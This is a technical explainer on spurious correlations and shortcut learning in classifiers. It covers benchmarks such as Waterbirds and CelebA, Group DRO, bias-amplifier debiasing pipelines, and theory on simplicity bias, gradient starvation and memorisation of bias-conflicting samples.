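# Spurious correlations and unsupervised model debiasing: how bias-amplifier models find and correct shortcut learning

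## Spurious correlations, shortcuts and how their harm is measured

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link in the training data between the correct answer and a property of the input that doesn't define that answer. For example, if most training photographs of waterbirds show the sea and most of those of landbirds show trees, a classifier can score well by recognising the background instead of the bird. A classifier that relies on the background will label a gull in a forest a landbird. Researchers call this kind of decision rule a shortcut, and debiasing means trying to train classifiers that don't use one. Unsupervised debiasing is harder because nobody specifies beforehand what the shortcut is.

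The usual test case is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. In the test images, each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

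| Group | Training images | Test images | Background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |

The two small training counts are easy to swap. The original paper gives the 95/5 split and identifies the 56 images as waterbirds on land. *ExMap* (2024), a later debiasing paper, gives the full set of counts, which match this split, since 5% of 1,113 waterbirds is about 56 and 5% of 3,682 landbirds is about 184.

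A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for water backgrounds and "landbird" for land backgrounds is right for 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. On the balanced test set, it is right for 2,897 of 5,794 images, exactly half, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing, and it is wrong on every image where the bird and background don't match.

The zero matters most to anyone who wants to recognise birds, but a common way of reporting results hides it. The test set is balanced and the training set is not, so Sagawa and colleagues score each of the four groups separately, then average the scores weighted by each group's share of the training data. The background-only rule therefore also gets an "average test accuracy" of 95.0%. Their conventionally trained network, a ResNet-50 (a standard image-recognition model), averaged only 2.3 points more,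 at 97.3%, and classified just 60.0% of its worst group correctly. Published figures for this baseline vary between papers.

### Terms and scores

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) calls the property that defines the label the core attribute, and a property that is merely correlated with the label the spurious attribute. In Waterbirds, the core attribute is the kind of bird and the spurious attribute is the background. A group consists of all samples that share one combination of label and spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. In this literature, "bias" means the dependence between spurious attribute and label in a dataset, or a model's reliance on that dependence. It does not mean prejudice in general, although the spurious attribute is gender in several of the datasets below.

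A sample is bias-aligned if the shortcut classifies it correctly and bias-conflicting if the shortcut gets it wrong. These definitions come from *Learning from Failure*, by Nam, Cha and colleagues, which calls a dataset biased when the spurious attribute *a* nearly determines the label *y*. This means H(*y* | *a*) ≈ 0, where H measures the uncertainty that remains about the label once the attribute is known. Waterbirds only partly meets this condition. By the counts above, knowing the background cuts the uncertainty about the type of bird from 0.78 bits to 0.24. On land backgrounds, 98% of the birds are landbirds, but so are 15% of the birds on water, because landbirds are more than three times as common as waterbirds.

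Worst-group accuracy is the test accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, define it, for a model *f* and groups *g*, in a form equivalent to

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\; \Pr\big(f(x) = y \mid g\big).$$

Bias-conflicting accuracy instead pools all the conflicting test samples, so it can differ widely from worst-group accuracy. If a model is right on 90% of landbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land, its worst-group accuracy is at most 60%. Its bias-conflicting accuracy is 83%, because the test set has 2,255 landbirds on water and only 642 waterbirds on land.

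Nam and colleagues also use an unbiased test set, with equally many samples for every combination of label and spurious attribute. If there are *k* classes, each with one matching attribute value, then one test sample in *k* is aligned and

$$\text{unbiased accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{k}\,\text{aligned accuracy} + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)\text{conflicting accuracy}.$$

A model that relies only on the shortcut therefore gets 10% unbiased accuracy on a ten-class problem and 50% on a two-class problem. An unbiased accuracy of 55% is far above that baseline with ten classes but only slightly above it with two.

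### Two training objectives

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss ℓ over the *n* training samples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of the worst group. With $n_g$ the number of training samples in group *g*,

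$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

A small calculation shows how much depends on the choice. Count a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, and compare the background-only rule with a rule that looks at the bird and errs on 10% of the images in every group. Under ERM the background rule has a loss of 0.05 and the bird rule 0.10, so the background rule wins. Under Group DRO the background rule has a loss of 1, because it is wrong on every waterbird on land, and the bird rule wins easily. (Real networks can do better than either rule, and they take up the background mainly because it is easier to learn.)

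The Group DRO algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, and scales each update by the weight of the sample's group. It also needs strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the network can fit its training data. Without it, Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO scored 41.1% on the worst group of the face dataset CelebA, the same as ERM. With regularisation and a search over training settings, Group DRO scored 91.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ERM, and 88.9% on the worst group of CelebA, compared with 47.8% for ERM.

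Those gains require a group label for every training sample, which unsupervised methods don't have. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats Group DRO with true group labels as an oracle that indicates how well a method might do if it could identify the exceptions perfectly. One can then measure an unsupervised method's success by the share of the gap between ERM and Group DRO that it closes. The paper's own method closed 75% of the gap, averaged over four datasets.

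Group DRO is a useful benchmark, but other methods can outperform it. On coloured digits with 0.5% exceptions, Nam and colleagues' unsupervised method reached 63.4% unbiased accuracy, compared with 59.7% for Group DRO. Group DRO minimises the worst group's training loss, which guarantees neither the best average over groups nor good performance on new samples from a very small group.

### The datasets

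Most of the evidence on unsupervised debiasing comes from eight datasets. Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, put the typical share of aligned samples at 95% or higher, but not all eight datasets reach that level.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Exceptions in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 240 of 4,795 (5.0%) |
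| CelebA | blond or not blond | gender | blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 (0.85%) |
| Colored MNIST | digit, 0 to 9 | colour of the digit | 0.5, 1, 2 or 5%, depending on the version |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object, ten classes | type of image corruption | 0.5, 1, 2 or 5%, depending on the version |
| BFFHQ | young or old | gender | 96 of 19,200 (0.5%) |
| BAR | one of six actions | place | few or none by design; no labels to count them |
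| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | negation word in the second sentence | entailments with negation: 1,521 of 206,175 (0.74%) |
| CivilComments | toxic or non-toxic | mention of a demographic identity | no single figure; 16 overlapping groups |

CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is the awkward case among the image datasets because its more plausible shortcut applies only to men. A classifier could label every man "not blond" and use hair color only for women, and this rule could be right on every training image except those of the 1,387 blond men. The symmetric shortcut, "women are blond, men are not", is less plausible because it would also make the 71,629 non-blond women in the training set bias-conflicting. Together with the blond men, they make up 45% of the data, so the rule would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 85% for a classifier that always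 answers "not blond". The test set contains 180 blond men, so the result on a single photograph changes accuracy for that group by more than half a percentage point.

Colored MNIST gives each handwritten digit its own colour, and Corrupted CIFAR-10 gives each class of object its own kind of damage, such as frost, blur or noise. Both are synthetic, so researchers can set the share of exceptions. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) report 249 exceptions among 55,000 digits and 228 among some 45,000 objects at the 0.5% setting. Each name refers to more than one dataset. *Learning from Failure* uses two selections of corruptions for Corrupted CIFAR-10, and Lee and colleagues use a third. The Colored MNIST in *ExMap* has only two classes, low and high digits, in red and green.

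BFFHQ (Biased FFHQ) consists of face photographs. In its training set, nearly all the young faces (aged 10 to 29) are women and nearly all the old faces (aged 40 to 59) are men. Lee and colleagues test only on conflicting images, because half of an unbiased test set would be aligned and would inflate a biased classifier's accuracy. On a version of the same face data, *BiaSwap* (2021) reports 98.6% accuracy on aligned test images for ordinary training, which would contribute 49 points of unbiased accuracy even if the model misclassified every conflicting image.

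Nam and colleagues built BAR (biased action recognition) to provide photographs with a less artificial bias. They chose six typical pairs of action and setting: climbing on a rock wall, diving underwater, fishing on a water surface, racing on a paved track, throwing on a playing field and vaulting against the sky. Images that show a typical pair went into the training set and the others into the evaluation set. The evaluation set therefore approximates a set of bias-conflicting samples, but as *BiaSwap* notes, BAR has no bias labels, so nobody can compute a true worst-group accuracy. The design also leaves few exceptions in the training data for methods that look for them.

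The remaining two datasets are text. Each item in MultiNLI is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used words such as "never" and "nothing" for contradictions, so negation became a cue for that label. In CivilComments the task is to spot toxic online comments, and the spurious attribute is the mention of any of eight identities, including female, Black, Muslim and LGBTQ. One comment can mention several, so the groups overlap. Liu and colleagues found no clear way to divide either dataset into aligned and conflicting samples, and they rely on worst-group accuracy for both. On CivilComments, their ERM model was less accurate on toxic comments than on non-toxic ones for seven of the eight identities (57.4% against 96.3% for comments that mention Christians) and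 equally accurate on both for the eighth, although a biased model would be expected to fail on harmless comments that mention a minority.

### What "unsupervised" leaves in

In unsupervised debiasing, "unsupervised" means that the training data have no labels for the spurious attribute. The methods still use class labels, so every training image is labeled "waterbird" or "landbird".

Many methods that train without group labels still use them elsewhere. Liu and colleagues, for example, choose their training settings on a validation set in which every sample has a group label. For Waterbirds, that set has 1,199 images, a quarter as many as the training set. Its makers balanced it, so it contains 599 exceptions, compared with 240 in the training set. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues don't use group labels for validation either, only to score the finished model, which is unavoidable when reporting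 worst-group accuracy.

Some human judgement also remains. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing whether the dataset contains a bias that networks learn sooner than the intended task. The method also assumes that the training data contain at least some exceptions to this bias.

### The pipeline

The methods differ in detail, but most follow the same four steps.

1. Train a bias amplifier, an auxiliary model meant to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible.
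2. Run the amplifier over the training samples and record its errors, or its loss on each sample.
3. Mark the samples with errors or high losses as likely exceptions. The marks are pseudo-labels: guesses, derived from a model, about which samples are bias-conflicting.
4. Train the target model, the classifier that people will actually use, so that the marked samples count for more.

On Waterbirds, the ideal amplifier classifies each image by its background alone. This rule is useless for recognising birds, but its 240 training errors are exactly the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. If each of those images appeared nineteen times, the training set would hold 3,498 landbirds on land and 3,496 on water, and 1,064 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water. The background would then carry almost no information about the type of bird, so a classifier would have to rely on other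 features.

Ciranni and colleagues distinguish two-step methods from end-to-end methods. Two-step methods finish training the amplifier, then train the target model on the amplifier's pseudo-labels. End-to-end methods train both models together and use the amplifier's current losses to continually adjust the target model's training.

A trained network used as the amplifier separates exceptions from aligned images less cleanly than the background-only rule does. It will misclassify some aligned images because they are hard, and these will be wrongly marked as exceptions. It will also classify some real exceptions correctly, either because it has learned something about birds or because it has memorised details unique to those images. These exceptions go unmarked, which matters because the training set has only 56 waterbirds on land.

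## Why networks learn the spurious attribute first

An amplifier trains on the same class labels as any other classifier. The labels in Waterbirds don't distinguish the bird from the background, so the pipeline works only if training favours the background by default. This happens on many datasets, but a strong correlation isn't enough. The spurious attribute must also be easier to learn than the core attribute.

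### When a correlation does harm

Nam and colleagues showed this by swapping which attribute was the target and which was spurious. They trained one network to recognise the digits in Colored MNIST, with colour as the spurious attribute, and another to recognise the colours, with the digit as the spurious attribute. They did the same with objects and corruptions in Corrupted CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test images after training on biased data (99% aligned samples) and on unbiased data.

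| Dataset | Network's task | Spurious attribute | Biased training | Unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colored MNIST | colour | digit | 99.97% | 100.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | corruption | object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

The correlation is equally strong in both directions, but it lowers accuracy substantially in only one. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if a model trained on the biased dataset is less accurate on unbiased test data than one trained on an unbiased dataset, and benign otherwise. They count the drop of about one point for corruptions as benign. They attribute the difference to colour being easier to learn than digit shape, and corruption easier than object type. They infer this from the accuracies, since they had no separate measure of difficulty.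 Applying the definition also requires an unbiased training set, which people who need debiasing rarely have.

Even a malignant bias need not fully determine a network's predictions. A classifier that used only colour would score 10% on the unbiased digits, but the network scored 50%. It correctly classified 44.83% of the conflicting test digits and practically all of the aligned ones.

### The gap in time

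Nam and colleagues also tracked the training loss of aligned and conflicting samples separately. Under a malignant bias, the aligned samples' loss quickly drops to almost zero. The conflicting samples' loss first rises, and starts to fall only after the aligned samples' loss is near zero. Under a benign bias, the two loss curves are nearly indistinguishable.

The loss on conflicting samples can rise while the average loss falls, because conflicting samples are rare. Suppose an untrained network gives each of ten digits a probability of 10%, so every sample has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The network then learns the colours, giving 99% to the digit that usually has the image's colour and splitting the remaining 1% evenly among the other nine. An aligned sample now has a loss of 0.01 and a conflicting one a loss of ln 900 ≈ 6.80. With 99 aligned samples for every conflicting one, the average loss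 has fallen to about 0.08.

Every bias amplifier exploits this gap in time. Some methods stop training early, and others, such as Nam and colleagues' Learning from Failure, give extra weight to the samples that the network already fits. Either way, most of the samples with a high loss should then be exceptions, but not all of them will be. Nam and colleagues compare their curves with earlier work by Arpit and colleagues, in which networks fitted the common patterns of correctly labelled samples before the random patterns of mislabelled ones. A landbird on land that is mislabelled "waterbird" therefore also has a high loss early in training, and an amplifier can't distinguish it from a real exception.

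### Simplicity bias

One explanation for this order is simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple decision rules before complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. If one class lies to the left of a point and the other to the right, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four.

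Shah and colleagues show the mechanism in a case they analyse mathematically. The first input coordinate is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second is 0 for one class and either +1 or −1 for the other, so it also determines the class, but with a more complex boundary. The remaining coordinates are noise. At the start of training, every sample pushes the weight on the first coordinate in the same helpful direction. On the second coordinate, the samples at +1 and −1 push in opposite directions and almost cancel out. Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer soon classifies new samples almost perfectly while its weights on the second coordinate remain close to their starting values. The weights on the first coordinate end up larger than those on the second by a factor of roughly √*d*, where *d* is the number of coordinates.

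In experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks relied entirely on the simplest feature. They trained networks on one simple and many complex features, all perfectly predictive. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the simple feature among the samples, but shuffling all the complex features made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. The researchers then stacked handwritten digits above photographs, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digits, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

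Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones predict the labels better. In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple one and reached about 95% accuracy on test data, although they reached 100% when trained without it. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had also fitted most of the training samples that the simple feature gets wrong, but in a way that didn't generalize to new ones. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* cites ten earlier works in which networks relied on one feature over another that was at least as predictive.

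These experiments don't show whether real spurious attributes are simple in this sense. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that they are, but it is hard to count the straight pieces needed to separate forests from lakes.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias leads a network to learn one feature first, and gradient starvation may then keep it from learning the other. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. The effect comes from cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. If a two-class network gives the correct label a probability *p*, the sample's gradient with respect to the network's output has size 1 − *p*, and this determines how strongly the sample changes the network. At the start, *p* is about 0.5. Once the background alone has raised it to 0.99, the gradient is fifty times smaller,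 so the network learns little from the sample about the bird.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, under strong assumptions about the data and the initial weights. Every sample of a class contains one feature, and a share *q* of them also contains a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so the second is conclusive wherever it appears. If training stops once the network is at least 1 − δ confident on every sample of the class, its confidence on a sample that has only the second feature is at most

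$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)^{-q}}.$$

With *q* = 0.1 and a required confidence of 99.99%, this comes to 72%. With *q* = 0.01 it is 52%, barely above chance. The network learns the second feature poorly here because the feature is rare, not because it is complex.

In another test from the same paper, the researchers brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs, then trained a standard network. The training images still contained all the usual signs of a cat or a dog. The network classified every modified test image correctly but only 43.2% of the unmodified ones, which is worse than guessing.

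*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition. Its analysis uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, an idealisation in which a network is so wide that its parameters barely change during training and its output is nearly a linear function of them. The analysis splits what such a network can learn into separate features, each with a strength *s*. If $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to feature 2, then feature 1 starves feature 2 when

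$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

that is, when making feature 1 stronger weakens the final response to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens for two features if the first is stronger and the two partly share the same samples.

Every Waterbirds image has both a bird and a background, and in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images both point to the correct label. Once a network has learned to use the background, the gradients from these aligned images shrink. The other 240 images keep large gradients because their backgrounds point to the wrong label. From then on, most of the gradient signal for learning about the birds comes from 5% of the images.

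The paper also tests a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs so that the network can't become extremely confident and the gradients don't vanish. On a two-class Colored MNIST whose test set reverses the link between colour and label, ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on greyscale images. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colours, because it did as badly as the ordinary one on blank coloured images, at 9.4%. But it had also learned the digits, and it usually relied on them when the two conflicted. On CelebA, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%.

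These results support the mechanism, with two reservations about the digit results. The researchers chose the training settings using the test environment. Deliberate label noise also means that digit shape predicts only 75% of the training labels, while colour predicts 80% to 90%, so colour was the more informative cue as well as the easier one.

### A condition for which feature comes first

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, a paper mainly about selecting training data, derive a condition that combines the strength of the features with the share of exceptions. Let α be the share of aligned samples, and let β_c and β_s be the strengths of the core and spurious features. The spurious feature dominates early in training if

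$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c.$$

The factor 2α − 1 comes from a simple count. Before training, the network on average favours neither class, so every sample pushes with equal force. All samples push the core part of the network in the same direction. For the spurious part, the aligned samples push one way and the exceptions the other, which leaves a net share of α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1. In Waterbirds this is (4,555 − 240)/4,795, or 0.90. The two parts therefore start to grow at the rates

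$$r_c = \frac{\beta_c}{2}, \qquad r_s = \frac{\beta_s(2\alpha-1)}{2}.$$

The two effects add on an aligned sample, giving r_c + r_s, and oppose each other on an exception, giving r_c − r_s. If r_s is larger, the network starts moving towards the wrong answer on the exceptions. The expected loss on the exceptions then rises above ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss from assigning equal probability to two classes, while the expected loss on the aligned samples falls below it. This reproduces the start of Nam and colleagues' loss curves.

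For α = 0.95, the condition is 0.9β_s > β_c, so the spurious feature needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. For α = 0.6, the condition is 0.2β_s > β_c, so it must be more than five times as strong. Since 2α − 1 can't exceed 1, a spurious feature that is weaker than the core feature never dominates at the start, however strong the correlation. This matches the benign cases in the reversal experiment.

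The theorem assumes that the network is in the NTK regime and that its average output before training is zero. It also assumes that the network is the sum of two parts with separate parameters, one that processes only the core feature and one that processes only the spurious feature, and that each feature's strength is the same in every sample. A real ResNet isn't divided this way, and the theorem covers only an initial period of unspecified length. The strengths are also abstract quantities that the paper doesn't measure on real data, so one can't use the condition to predict whether a network will learn the spurious feature first on a new dataset.

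Fazla and Hashemi offer some evidence from a real network, a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. They fed it the birds and the backgrounds of landbird-on-land images separately, and its response to the backgrounds settled much faster than its response to the birds. They also report that a toy simulation changes behaviour where the condition predicts, but this check is less convincing. The simulation multiplies the inputs by β_c and β_s, so the strengths as the theorem defines them are β_c² and β_s². By the paper's derivation, the change should come at β_s²(2α − 1) = β_c².

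### After the first steps

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) drops the NTK assumption and follows a network with one hidden layer through a longer period of training. The inputs are strings of *d* values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, and the third value matches the label in all but a few samples. A linear rule can read off the third value but can't determine whether the first two differ.

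In the first phase, both features grow exponentially, but the spurious one starts ahead by a factor of about √*d*. In the second phase, the network is already confident on the aligned samples, which suppresses the growth of the core feature, much as in gradient starvation. As *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned samples and 0% on exceptions, even when the network has enough data that it would learn the core rule if the spurious feature were absent.

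The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as *d* grows. With a fixed share, simulations show that the core feature can eventually overtake the spurious one, though the network doesn't forget the shortcut. For an idealised single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the core feature then grows at the rate

$$R = 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

This gives 0.28 for 5% exceptions, 0.09 for 1% and 0.05 for 0.5%, so the core feature emerges about five times more slowly at 0.5% than at 5%. The model also draws new samples at every step, whereas real training repeats the same few exceptions many times, which lets the network memorise them instead of learning the core feature.

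Batch size also affects how much a network relies on the shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that a network trained on two-class Colored MNIST learned colour before digit shape, and that smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour. Assuming that separate subnetworks for the two features already exist, they also derive that training on the full dataset at each step favours the shortcut, while training on small batches favours the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, in which small steps still end in the shortcut, is consistent with these results because it requires very large batches.

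*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large updates can "reset" a neuron's growing use of the spurious feature, and tentatively attributes these updates to errors on conflicting samples. On synthetic data in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained with the Adam optimiser relied more on the core features than networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). But switching to Adam didn't help in a small two-dimensional example in *Gradient Starvation*, so the evidence on optimisers is mixed. If the favourable results hold more widely, someone building a bias amplifier, which is meant to rely on the spurious feature, should use large batches, a low learning rate and plain SGD.

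### Where "easier" does not mean "spurious"

Amplifiers treat whatever a network learns late as a likely exception, and this can fail even when the bias is malignant. Fazla and Hashemi extend their analysis to samples whose features differ in strength. Suppose that 95% of the images are aligned and that backgrounds are on average twice as strong as birds. The loss on an exception then rises at the start of training only if its background is more than 1/(2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.56 times as strong as its bird. A large, clear waterbird in front of a blurred patch of forest could fall below that threshold. The network would then begin learning it correctly right away, so an amplifier would tend to miss it.

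Some samples are hard for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that simplicity bias can harm some groups even in balanced data without an obvious shortcut, because one group is more complex for the network than another. An amplifier would mark many samples from the harder group as exceptions, even though they don't contradict any spurious attribute.

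When the bias is benign, the network learns the core attribute first. Gradient starvation then helps, because it keeps the network from fitting irrelevant details. An amplifier trained on such data would classify well, and its remaining errors would be mostly difficult or mislabelled images. Giving those images more weight could make the target model worse than ordinary training would.

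## How memorising the exceptions keeps a classifier on the shortcut

The exceptions keep producing large gradients after a network has learned the shortcut, but these gradients don't necessarily make it learn the core attribute. Large networks often reach a training loss near zero, so they fit the exceptions too, yet they still misclassify many new exceptions. The usual explanation is that the network memorises each exception through details peculiar to that image, such as the pattern of branches behind one particular gull, and that these details don't help with any other image.

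### Cows, camels and noise

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, study this in a model simple enough to analyse. The task is to tell cows (*y* = +1) from camels (*y* = −1), and the background *a* is either grass (+1) or sand (−1). The background matches the animal in 90% of the training samples but only 50% of the test samples. Each input has three parts:

$$x = (x_y,\ \gamma x_a,\ \epsilon), \qquad x_y \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_y^2), \quad x_a \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_a^2), \quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_\epsilon^2 I_d).$$

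The first part is the core feature, which depends on the animal. The second is the spurious feature, which depends on the background. The factor γ = 5 makes it stronger and therefore faster to learn. The third part is *d* random numbers that differ between samples and contain no information about the animal or background, like the arrangement of pebbles in one photograph.

Bayat and colleagues first train a classifier with almost no noise. It starts by learning the background, which lets it correctly classify the 90% of images where the background matches the animal. The remaining loss comes from cows on sand and camels on grass. Only the animal distinguishes a cow on sand from a camel on sand, so the classifier has to shift its weight to this core feature. It then also classifies new exceptions correctly.

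With the noise added, the classifier again learns the background first. But it can now correct its answer for each cow on sand by memorising that image's unique noise pattern. The training loss falls to zero while the classifier still relies on the background, so almost no gradient remains for learning to recognise the animal. A new cow on sand has a different noise pattern, so the classifier labels it a camel.

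### The theorem

Bayat and colleagues state a theorem about this for a linear classifier trained by ERM with a small penalty λ on the squared size of its weights. The number of training samples *n* grows and λ shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that λ√*n* still grows. More than 50.1% of the training samples must be aligned. The classifier then fits every training sample, and its prediction ŷ for a new sample depends on the noise:

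- Without noise (σ_ε → 0), the probability that ŷ = *y* approaches 1, so the classifier uses the animal.
- With noise (σ_ε bounded away from zero), the probability that ŷ = *a* approaches 1, so it uses the background. This case also requires *d* ≫ log *n* and γ ≫ σ_ε√(*d*/*m*), where *m* is the number of aligned training samples.

In the noisy case, the classifier is right on every new aligned sample and wrong on every new exception, which gives 50% accuracy on the test set. The condition on *d* makes the noise patterns of different samples nearly orthogonal, so memorising one sample barely affects the others. The condition on γ ensures that the classifier learns the spurious feature faster than the noise.

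The proof uses the fact that the trained weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs, so they contain a little of each sample's noise. Let *C* be the amount a cow adds to the score for "cow", and *S* the amount grass adds. Sand then subtracts *S*, and the classifier predicts "cow" if the total is positive.

| Image | Score for "cow" |
|---|---|
| Cow on sand, in the training set | *C* − *S* + *M* |
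| Cow on sand, new | *C* − *S* |

*M* is the contribution of the image's own noise pattern. It is zero for a new image because training did not fit the weights to that image's noise. If the images have no noise, *M* is zero for training images too, so the classifier can fit the training cow only if *C* is larger than *S*. It then also classifies new cows on sand correctly. If the images do have noise, *M* can make up the difference while *S* remains larger than *C*.

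The penalty on the weights decides which of these solutions the classifier reaches. As λ shrinks, a linear classifier approaches the solution with the smallest squared weights that gives every training sample a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Using the animal alone takes a weight of 1. Using the background alone takes a weight of only 1/5, or 0.04 when squared, because the feature is five times as strong. But it leaves each of the *k* exceptions with a score of −1, which the noise weights must raise by 2. If the noise patterns are orthogonal, this adds 4/(σ_ε²*d*) per exception, so memorising wins when

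$$0.04 + \frac{4k}{\sigma_\epsilon^2 d} < 1,$$

that is, when σ_ε²*d* is more than about 4.2 times the number of exceptions. The fewer the exceptions, the cheaper it is to memorise them.

This calculation also suggests that the theorem's condition on *d* is too weak. With ten million samples, a million of them exceptions, and a thousand noise dimensions with σ_ε = 1, *d* is far larger than log *n* ≈ 16, and γ = 5 easily meets its own condition. But a linear classifier can't memorise a million exceptions with a thousand noise weights, so the number of noise dimensions has to grow with the number of exceptions. This requirement is mild for image benchmarks. A Waterbirds image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the training set has only 240 exceptions.

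Memorisation does harm when it replaces learning the core feature, but not when it accounts for errors that the core feature can't explain, such as wrong labels. Bayat and colleagues also fit regression models to a curve whose training values contain random errors. With very weak noise features (a standard deviation of 0.0001), the model learns the curve and uses the noise features only to fit the errors, so it still predicts new points well. With noise features ten times stronger, it learns the curve only partially and memorises the rest.

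### Do larger models memorise more?

If spare capacity lets a network memorise, larger networks might do worse on the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a loss that uses group labels to give every group the same total weight. On CelebA, they varied the width of a small ResNet. The narrowest network couldn't fit all the training data and reached 74.4% worst-group accuracy, while networks wide enough to fit every training image scored below 40%. On Waterbirds, they trained linear classifiers on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. The best classifier used 90 combinations and reached 73.4% worst-group accuracy, while those that fitted all the training data reached 57.6% at most. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

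Simulations linked the effect to the spurious feature. When the researchers replaced that feature with pure noise, or made the groups the same size, the largest models did best on the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models tend towards solutions that memorise as few samples as possible. In their theoretical model, unlike that of Bayat and colleagues, the core feature is unreliable. A classifier that uses it must memorise the fixed fraction of all *n* training samples in which it is misleading, whereas one that uses the shortcut must memorise only the *n*_min exceptions. The squared size of the weights grows in proportion to *n* for the first classifier and *n*_min for the second, so training favours the shortcut when exceptions are rare. They prove that a large enough linear model then misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group, but the proof assumes at least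 2,000 aligned samples for every exception, compared with 19 in Waterbirds.

The same analysis explains why reweighting can fail. Once a linear model can fit every sample, training it with or without group weights produces the same final classifier. Discarding aligned samples works better because it reduces the number of samples that a classifier based on the core feature would have to memorise. On CelebA, a large network trained on a group-balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy. In the last step of the debiasing pipeline, giving more weight to an exception achieves little if the target model can memorise it.

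Later work found limits to the result on size. Sagawa and colleagues had already found that ordinary training, without reweighting, gave poor worst-group accuracy at every size, below 50% on CelebA and about 56% on Waterbirds. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) applied ordinary training to several families of image and text networks and found that larger networks never did noticeably worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, while size made little difference on CelebA or for networks trained from scratch. Pretraining may help because it gives the network features for recognising birds, which make the core attribute easier to use.

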